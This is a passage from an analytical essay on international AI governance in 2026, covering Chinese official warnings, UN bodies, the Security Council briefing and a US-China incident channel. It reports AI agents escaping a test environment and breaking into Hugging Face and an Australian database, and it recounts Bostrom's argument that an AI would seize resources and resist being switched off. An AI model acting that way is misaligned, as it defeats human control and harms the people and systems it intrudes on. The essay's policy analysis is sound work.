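On balance, Rendall and colleagues still seem right that the government is not yet racing, though they warn that talk of a race could push China into one. It is less clear that their finding defeats the argument Thompson describes, since a government can refuse to slow down without racing, for example because it wants economic growth or suspects a trick. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing does see calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. A company that is merely catching up does not avoid the danger either,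 since it will build the same systems a few months later.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

Official Chinese writing about loss of control changed several times during 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Zhong Yan compared the models to a student who climbs out of an exam to search the teacher's drawers for the answers, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Zhong wrote that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk. Zhong also criticized the American approach to AI for putting too little emphasis on safety.

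By September, Beijing's tone had cooled. After a week of warnings from American company leaders that AI might destroy humanity, it rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*. That Sunday, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that did not mention human extinction. His main concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could upset social stability, and his second was cyberattacks that harvest personal information. This fits the link that Guo and Zhang found between safety and stability in official Chinese texts.

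Qing gives a much graver warning in his essay, which appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. He writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. He warns that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI's abilities grow very rapidly, AI might develop goals that humans did not intend and could even threaten human survival. He adds that no single country could contain such risks.

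According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Party officials read *Qiushi* for guidance on doctrine, so its editors are unlikely to have printed the passage carelessly. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), published on Qiushi's website on 27 November, after the Shenzhen meeting, repeated the passage word for word.

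The warning's importance is also easy to overstate. It takes up one sentence in a long list of problems that includes deepfakes and biased algorithms, and Qing doesn't propose that anyone slow AI development. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

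He also blames "individual countries" for treating everything about AI as a matter of security, imposing export controls and forming small clubs outside the United Nations. In his account, this has destroyed the trust that the great powers would need to control military AI or assess risks together. Qing thus warns on behalf of humanity and, in the same essay, complains that the United States treats AI as a security matter. He does not seem to see a contradiction, and there may not be one, since he accepts the danger but objects to Washington's way of dealing with it.

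A change in the law would be firmer evidence that leaders' beliefs have changed. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system (ifeng, *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*, 2026). Fast AI development remains a goal too. In *准确把握人工智能的发展逻辑与治理路径*, Wang Peirong (2026) quotes Xi as wanting AI to be a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily.

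China's existing rules are vague about dangerous AI capabilities, so a new law could add a lot. Wasil and Durgin quote 2024 security requirements that companies "treat with caution" any model able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. The same requirements are far more exact about speech. A company must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row or five times in a day. If the new standards are as precise about self-copying as the old ones are about forbidden content, Chinese developers will face a real limit. This would lend some support to Sears's theory, because the warning would have come before the policy while the balance of power stayed much the same.

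### A bid for influence?

Critics of WAICO doubt that it has much to do with safety. In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the human rights group Article 19 describes it as one of several parallel institutions led by China. He argues that China can make state control of information look like normal international practice by training officials and setting technical standards, without having to replace the existing bodies. Blablová expects WAICO to give China a standing group of supporters at the United Nations and new markets for its AI. The economist Alicia García Herrero thinks Xi wants Chinese open models to become the world's default and undercut American companies, although she doubts that Chinese developers can make money by giving their models away.

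The other objections concern what China has left out. WAICO is limited to civilian AI, so it will not cover the Chinese military's programmes. China has not offered inspections either, and Chatham House doubts that it could accept them. Outsiders can already test models with published weights, but they cannot see the models that Chinese companies are still training or have decided not to release. An agreement to prevent loss of control would have to cover those models above all.

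Defenders of China's position can fairly reply that Western governments have made the same omissions. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and the United States has not invited Chinese inspectors into its AI companies. States that found international organisations normally want influence, and a country that gets useful training from WAICO benefits whatever Beijing's motives are. Blablová adds that WAICO could make AI safer. Prompts can bypass the safeguards of some leading Chinese models more easily than those of Western ones, and members might press for better testing.

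Chinese scholars are suspicious of American motives too. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argues that American talk of "existential risks" from the most advanced models makes Silicon Valley's companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. The argument has some merit, since company heads did sign the extinction statement. But the warning could still be true even if it serves the companies' interests, and *Qiushi* has now printed much the same one.

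The reply is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but it does less to reassure an American official who wants to know whether a Chinese company is letting an AI system train its own successor. China's proposals include a promise of human control but no way for another country to check it. Gromyko's first proposals in 1946, made while Stalin's scientists were building a bomb, had much the same weakness.

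## Appeals to the United Nations in the name of humanity

Chinese officials want the United Nations to lead AI governance. So do many of the people who fear that humans could lose control of AI, because nearly every government belongs to the UN and people warning on everyone's behalf have no other obvious body to address. The computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might one day take control, and a new wave of public warnings began in 2014. The Security Council first met specifically about this danger in September 2026.

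### From a philosopher's book to a call for prohibition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people could be dangerous even if nobody gave it a harmful goal. His best-known example is a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. It could make more with more metal and electricity, and none if somebody switched it off, so it would have reason to seize resources and keep people from stopping it. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

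The physicist Stephen Hawking brought the idea to a much larger audience. In May 2014, he and three other scientists warned in *The Independent* that creating AI could be the last event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. That December, he told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Neither warning included demands on governments, but several later appeals did.

| Date | Appeal | Some of the signatories | Request to governments |
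|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Letter on "robust and beneficial" AI | Hawking, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind | None (the signatories wanted more safety research) |
| July 2015 | Letter on autonomous weapons | Hawking, Musk, Hassabis, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak | Ban offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| March 2023 | "Pause Giant AI Experiments" | Yoshua Bengio, Musk, Wozniak | Impose a moratorium if companies did not quickly pause their largest training runs for six months |
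| May 2023 | Statement on extinction | Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Bengio, Hinton, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba | Agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026 |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Bengio, Hinton, Wozniak, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it |

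The heads of the leading AI companies mostly signed the appeals that required little of them. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement, but not the call for a pause two months earlier or the call for a prohibition two years later. Musk signed the pause letter, along with more than 30,000 other people, and started a new AI company the same year. No leading developer paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

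The Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the call for red lines at the General Assembly. Its backers let governments choose the prohibitions but offered examples, such as bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons or releasing systems that can copy themselves without permission. Their deadline is a few weeks away, and governments have not started negotiating.

The signatories of the October 2025 statement included Steve Bannon, who had been Donald Trump's chief strategist, Susan Rice, who had worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. An appeal in the name of humanity could therefore win support across American party lines and in China, but almost none of the signatories held an office from which they could prohibit anything.

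### What the General Assembly set up

The United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the American ambassador, said it would "build international consensus on a shared approach" to designing and using AI (Dumas Clarion, 2024). The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping poorer countries build up their own AI, also without a vote.

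Both resolutions leave out military AI, and neither is binding. The Assembly took up military uses separately in December 2024, in a resolution from the Netherlands and South Korea that mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. It passed by 159 votes to 2. Russia and North Korea voted against it, and five countries abstained.

In September 2024 governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025, again without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality. They review existing research and publish a yearly summary that may inform policy but not prescribe it. They have no right to enter a company's offices or test an unreleased model.

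The United States made its opposition formal in February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members. Paraguay cast the only other vote against. An American diplomat called the panel a serious overreach of the UN's mandate. The objection is a little surprising, because the panel can't tell anyone what to do and two of its 40 members are American.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has even less power. Ministers, companies and campaigners meet for up to two days a year to compare their approaches, and the two ambassadors who chair the meeting write a summary. The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next will be in New York in 2027. Like the panel, the dialogue covers only civilian AI.

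Of the five levels of coordination, the panel could help with the first, a shared description of the risk, and the dialogue with the second, the exchange of information. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants them to do much more. On 24 November 2026 he told the Security Council that governments should use both bodies to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wants a framework for managing AI risk with independent oversight. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where makers have to answer for what they build. But it is mostly national regulators who hold those makers to account, and they can ground an aircraft or withdraw a drug, while neither of the UN's AI bodies has any similar power.

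### A "globalist scheme"

World leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly in late September 2026, shortly after Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, cites a UN count that found 128 of the 194 speeches raised AI, up from five four years earlier. Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with climate change and inequality.

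On 22 September Guterres told the Assembly that AI agents were "going rogue" and asked the leading countries to share information about new safety risks. Later that day Trump said that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports. He said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution, but promised that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely.

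Trump also said that the people who had warned about global warming were now warning that AI would kill everyone, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). His claim was more about these people than about AI, and in the terms of securitization theory, he denied that they had any standing to declare an emergency.

Leaders of more than 20 countries, mostly European, had called for binding safety measures on advanced AI before the Assembly opened. Neither the United States nor China joined them.

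### Four requests to the Security Council

France used its presidency of the Security Council that month to call a meeting on 23 September. The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but had never focused on the safety of increasingly capable systems. Ministers had recent examples to consider. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over five days during their July break-in at Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

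France invited four outside speakers who all thought AI was dangerous but asked for different remedies. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of their requests.

Bengio, a co-chair of the UN panel, wanted the strongest measures. He called for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, and licensing of the most advanced systems. Licensing reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring a company to satisfy a regulator before it goes ahead, rather than requiring the regulator to find a fault. The threats he named were catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power.

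Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems, so that states could check each other's promises, and common tests for misuse and loss of control. Governments would notify one another of serious incidents. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop biological weapons by any means, so the ban would add less than it might seem to. It would matter more if it obliged governments to ensure that AI companies' products could not help a terrorist. These requests were milder than the one in his essay, where he had asked companies to improve their models more slowly.

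Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people could monitor them and keep them safe. If each company judges its own evidence, this is much the same promise OpenAI and others made in Seoul. He asked governments for more modest measures, including common standards for measuring what AI can do, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly discovered weaknesses in software.

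Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke as the victim of an AI attack, but he was the least inclined to restrict the technology. He worried most that a few companies and countries would have powerful AI while everyone else did not. He asked for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent has done, and for wider use of open-source AI. He also warned against stories that make AI sound like science fiction.

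Delangue's own experience gave him a good argument. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Safeguards meant to stop attackers had made the American tools less useful to a company under attack. This reasoning is much harder to apply to biology, because publishing a recipe for a virus does not help hospitals produce a vaccine equally fast.

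A government could not adopt all four speakers' proposals in full. Wider access to capable open models would make it harder to enforce the ban Amodei wanted, and Bengio's licences might well prevent the publication of some of those models. But all four wanted better incident reporting, which would have been the easiest place for the Council to start.

### What the governments replied

Speaking for the United States, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios said worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure" (quoted in Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council...*). He instead offered allies and partners a share in the benefits. He did not object to countries talking about AI, but warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

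China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and wanted a global framework based on broad consensus. Much of his speech was about access, according to Xinhua's text. He said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and that nobody should force countries to choose sides in technology. He also promoted China's new organisation in Shanghai. On safety, he called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and for a crackdown on terrorists' use of AI. When discussing military AI, he demanded that humans keep the final decision.

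The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) contrasts the American refusal with China's openness to international oversight within the UN. The contrast is real, but China has not had to give anything up for its position so far. As long as the United States rejects any UN control, Beijing can support oversight without finding out what inspectors would want to see. Fu did not offer to let anyone examine an unreleased Chinese model, and China could block a framework that requires broad consensus.

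The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared AI with the atom and wanted governments to write common rules within the UN. He said the development of AI's capabilities must keep pace with people's ability to understand and control the risks. Following that principle would mean slowing down whenever safety research fell behind. His position was also a marked change from the Paris summit of 2025, where his government had pushed such dangers off the programme.

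Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the company heads were right to tell governments that they could not leave it to companies to prevent disaster. But he looked to the G20 for a single set of global standards. The G20 includes the United States and China and has no veto, but it cannot bind its members. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham then urged nations to agree on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

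Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, complained about denied technology but also accepted part of the case for limits. He said that humans must decide how fast AI's capabilities grow and what those capabilities are. He objected to a few countries setting the pace and holding everyone else back, which could turn safety into a strategy of exclusion. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) quotes him as saying that decisions "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals", and he wanted them made in open forums under the UN.

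Russia's deputy ambassador also favoured human control, but said that each state should decide what that means for itself, according to Xinhua's Chinese report on the meeting. At this one meeting, "human control" covered decisions to kill in war, limits on the growth of AI's capabilities, and each country's right to make its own rules, which gives some support to Guo and Zhang's view that governments use the same words for different things. But Kratsios understood what the others wanted and rejected it, so the American refusal was not due to a misunderstanding.

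### Why the Council could not act

The Security Council is the only UN body that can issue orders binding on all states. An order needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Under the Charter, a country that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on binding measures. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, can therefore veto any limit on their own companies. Baruch tried to remove the veto for atomic energy in 1946 but failed.

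The meeting of 23 September was also only a briefing. No government had proposed a draft rule, so the members had nothing to vote on and the United States did not have to use its veto. The invited speakers did not agree on a rule either, so it would have been hard to write one that day. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, adds that many of the UN's working methods date from the age of telegrams, while AI changes faster than diplomats can reach a consensus.

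The Council has sometimes made general rules about dangerous technology despite the veto. In 2004 it unanimously ordered every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The permanent members could agree because the rule applied to groups they all feared and did not affect their own nuclear weapons.

A similar rule on AI seems possible. It could ban AI-made biological weapons, as Amodei has proposed, or target terrorists' use of AI, as Fu has urged. Even Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that the United States would develop an AI system to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention, and said he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. But such a rule would do little about loss of control, because that danger comes from the leading developers' own experiments, and most of those developers work in the United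 States and China.

### The American case against UN control

The American government used to be friendlier to the UN's work on AI. In December 2024 it chose AI as the subject of a Security Council meeting. VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good* reports that Secretary of State Antony Blinken said there that AI could do enormous good but also threaten international peace. Nine months later Kratsios told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. As with the summits, the shift came after a change of president, without a change in the balance of power. But the Biden administration never offered to submit American companies to binding UN rules either.

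One argument against UN control is that delaying AI would do harm. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, argued in June 2026 that governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes his alternative, "innovation sovereignty", in which free-market countries work together and each contributes to new inventions, instead of trying to own every part of the technology. If AI is about to produce new medicines, a rule that delays it for a few years will also lead to deaths, and the people who die for lack of a treatment will be less visible than the victims of an accident.

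Opponents of UN control also object to who would be in charge. American voters can vote out their own government if it regulates AI badly, but they have no such power over a majority of UN members, many of which are dictatorships. Some of those governments would like international rules to help them control what their citizens read. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary on the 2025 speech, stresses that the UN will not dictate American policy. Supporters of this view can also point to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew for years while the United States obeyed the treaty banning such weapons. A UN limit on AI without inspections might slow only the countries that kept to it.

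These are good reasons to be wary of a UN agency with power over AI companies, but less convincing reasons to refuse common tests or a system for reporting incidents, which is most of what the speakers wanted. The argument about voters also supports international coordination, since Australians had no vote on how OpenAI tested its agents, one of which got into their government's data. Washington seems to accept this up to a point, because in the same week it was discussing a way to notify China about AI incidents.

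Neither Trump nor Kratsios made the argument one would expect from the security dilemma, that the United States would accept limits if it could trust China to keep them. Trump had called the danger a "hoax" eight days before his speech. A president who believes that has no reason to restrain AI, even with perfect verification. This fits the part of Sears's theory about leaders' beliefs. It also suggests why the rise from five speeches to 128 changed so little, since most of the additional speakers led countries that were not building the most advanced AI.

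### Can the companies speak for humanity?

Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless kept making most of those decisions and competing to build better models. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," Bengio said, rejecting the usual explanation that neither company can stop while the other continues.

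In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a company that slows down alone may lose to a less careful one, so the companies' excuse has some merit. But a leader in the model can also use part of its lead for safety, so any company with a comfortable lead would find Bengio's complaint hard to answer.

Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the warnings are a form of marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and that appeals to investors. He replied that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. That is a good reply about the incidents, since Hugging Face published its own timeline and had no interest in flattering OpenAI, but it does not prove that a future system will escape permanently.

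Warning the public has also been risky for the companies. After Amodei's essay appeared, Trump singled him out and wrote of the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI firms. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in an earlier dispute. These risks make it less likely that Amodei was only looking for publicity.

Rules can help large companies even when their leaders are sincere. If a licence cost 20 million dollars a year, a company with revenue of 20 billion would spend a thousandth of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of 100 million would spend a fifth. This worry is strongest if the rules cover ordinary AI products. Bengio wants licences for the most advanced systems, and anyone who can afford to train one can probably afford the licence. Delangue also has an interest, because Hugging Face depends on developers continuing to publish their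 models.

Industry leaders disagree about a slowdown. Musk and Altman supported Amodei's call for one, but Jensen Huang, then still the head of Nvidia, called the fears overblown. In August, Mark Zuckerberg called for faster American innovation, nearly the opposite of what Amodei wanted. Huang sold chips to the companies in the race, and Zuckerberg's company was trying to catch up with the leaders, so their reassurances deserve the same suspicion as the others' warnings.

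Support for a slowdown has also created a legal problem. On 18 September, five days before the Council met, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public statements by the companies' leaders in favour of slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to produce less, because customers then pay more or get worse products. A court might take a similar view of an agreement to release weaker models than the companies could build.

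The subscribers will have to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court has held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to prove one, and similar public opinions are probably weaker evidence. Antitrust law also allows companies to jointly ask the American government for rules that would restrict competition, although it is less clear that this protection covers an appeal to the UN. A company that slows down on its own breaks no antitrust law, so Bengio's criticism still applies.

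Antitrust law makes a voluntary industry-wide slowdown harder to arrange. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let companies talk about safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The safest legal route would be for the government to order a slowdown, which Trump has refused to do. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance could let rival companies compare safety tests without fear of a lawsuit, but it would probably not cover an agreement to stop training larger models.

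## Direct talks between the United States and China

The four experts who addressed the Security Council on 23 September 2026 all wanted governments to report AI incidents to one another. The Council decided nothing, but a day later Trump received Xi at the White House, and the United States and China agreed to set up their own reporting channel. Scientists and former officials had been working toward such an agreement since 2019.

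### Scientists before diplomats

Diplomats use the term "track two" for talks between people who know a government's thinking but cannot commit it to anything. In 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's security centre in Beijing began such talks on AI in war. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had also held two unannounced meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023.

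The International Dialogues on AI Safety produced the most specific proposals. In Beijing in March 2024, the Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- help people design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own;
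- persistently mislead its designers about what it can do.

In Venice that September, the scientists called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies.

The influence of these meetings is hard to judge. Andrew Yao, who helped convene the dialogues, is one of China's most honoured scientists, and Xi wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his work. That is better access than most Western signatories have to their own leaders. But the letter was about teaching and research, and neither government has adopted the five prohibitions.

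### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans sent technology specialists from the White House and the State Department. The diplomat in charge of relations with North America led the Chinese delegation, which suggests that Beijing saw AI mainly as one part of its difficult relationship with the United States. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

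Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published this position. China's agreement was somewhat unexpected because it had suspended nuclear arms control talks four months earlier over American arms sales to Taiwan.

The Lima statement was easy for both sides to agree to, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval. It doesn't address a more likely danger, which is that an early-warning system could use AI to alert a president to incoming missiles and recommend a response. If the president had ten minutes to decide and no other information, a human would formally keep control, but the software's output would largely determine the decision.

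### Two texts from one summit

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance credits the first meeting, in Beijing in May, with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Xi spoke of "strategic stability" because China wanted to put off new tariffs and export controls and gain time.

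In September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who normally negotiate about trade, met in New York. According to Roytburg, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security, and China's commerce ministry called the discussion the two countries' first dialogue on AI. It was presumably the first only since Trump's return, because the Geneva meeting had taken place more than two years earlier. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

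The leaders disagreed more in their public remarks on 24 September. That morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the Justice Department. A few hours later Xi stood next to him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Two days later, each government published a list of results. The American list, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of SI, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The same commitments are item seven of eight in the Chinese list, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The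 wording is nearly identical, except that the forum is the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", the channel is for "AI incidents", and the next exchange is due "in" rather than "by" November.

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry did not mention this and used "AI" throughout. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

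The difference in wording could cause confusion because not everyone knows that the American government means AI in general by "SI". Read literally, an "SI incident" involves a machine far more capable than people, while an "AI incident" could be a deepfake of a minor official. Two officials reading the two texts could disagree about whether an ordinary coding agent that hacked a hospital was worth a message. They could not settle this from the texts, because neither government defined an incident. Stan (2026) noted the American omission in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

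According to the Chinese list, the two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This commitment may matter as much, because if an AI system caused a military scare, officers would probably use that channel rather than one that treasury and trade officials had designed.

### What Bessent expected from the dialogue

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said that the United States and China would keep competing over AI but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He also said either government would be able to alert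 the other directly to a serious incident.

Under this narrow agenda, officials would describe how each country tests its models, but neither country would have to test a model, show the results to the other or hold back a model that failed. China had not publicly confirmed that its officials would do even this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that testing and human authority were on the American list of subjects but not in China's summary.

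### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. Three accounts of the meeting differ on how strong an agreement the two leaders reached about AI.

Trump said that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but did not describe any, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest, without explaining what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants guardrails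 that only Washington and Beijing control.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's official account, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not present this recommendation as an agreement, but it does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

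Bessent made the largest claim on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both presidents agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

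The narrowest of these promises would require a person only to approve the start of an offensive, after which thousands of drones could select their own targets, so it would place almost no limits on either army. The broadest would require a person to take part whenever a drone selected a target. That would go further than anything the United States accepted at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which were ending that same night with American diplomats still against a treaty.

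No written statement released after the summit includes the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. In Lima, by contrast, both governments had published the same commitment. Bessent's account of the conversation may well be accurate, but until China confirms it, the Chinese military has no public commitment to follow.

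The next exchange in the dialogue was due in November. It is unclear whether a session separate from the summit took place. The governments had not announced a date for one by 17 November, and neither the Chinese account of the summit nor Bessent's remarks the next day mentioned one. Yonhap had assumed in September that the "next exchange" meant the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If that was right, the exchange took place and led to Trump's unspecified guardrails, Xi's recommendation and Bessent's unwritten agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

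### What an incident channel needs

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and in Australia illustrate the channel's purpose. If a similar agent got into a Chinese power company's control system during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese engineers would see an expert intrusion from American computers, and their government might treat it as the start of a war.

To prevent that, the two governments would need to agree on a threshold at which the Americans would have to send a warning. They would also need people on duty at both ends with the authority to wake a minister, rules on replying, and a way to give useful details without revealing secrets.

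*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The real hotline was a pair of teleprinters. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Kennedy in full. The two governments agreed the following June to set up a direct link, which began working in August 1963. They chose written messages partly because a leader on the telephone can mishear or say something rash.

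| Requirement | US–Soviet hotline | US–China AI channel, as far as is public |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Time of emergency" in 1963; listed nuclear incidents from 1971 | A "serious" incident, without a definition |
| Staff | Operators on duty day and night | Unknown |
| Duty to respond | Prompt delivery to the head of government, but no duty to reply | Unknown |
| Protection of secrets | Cipher machines on commercial sale, so that neither side revealed its own | Unknown |

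The hotline also began without a precise threshold. It was not until 1971 that the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of an accidental or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and start a war. The AI channel could likewise open first and get a precise threshold later. But the hotline's teleprinters worked from the first day, and a nuclear emergency was hard to miss. An AI incident may look for days like a routine computer fault or the work of a criminal, so the threshold matters more from the start.

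The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could watch where they flew and see that he had told the truth.

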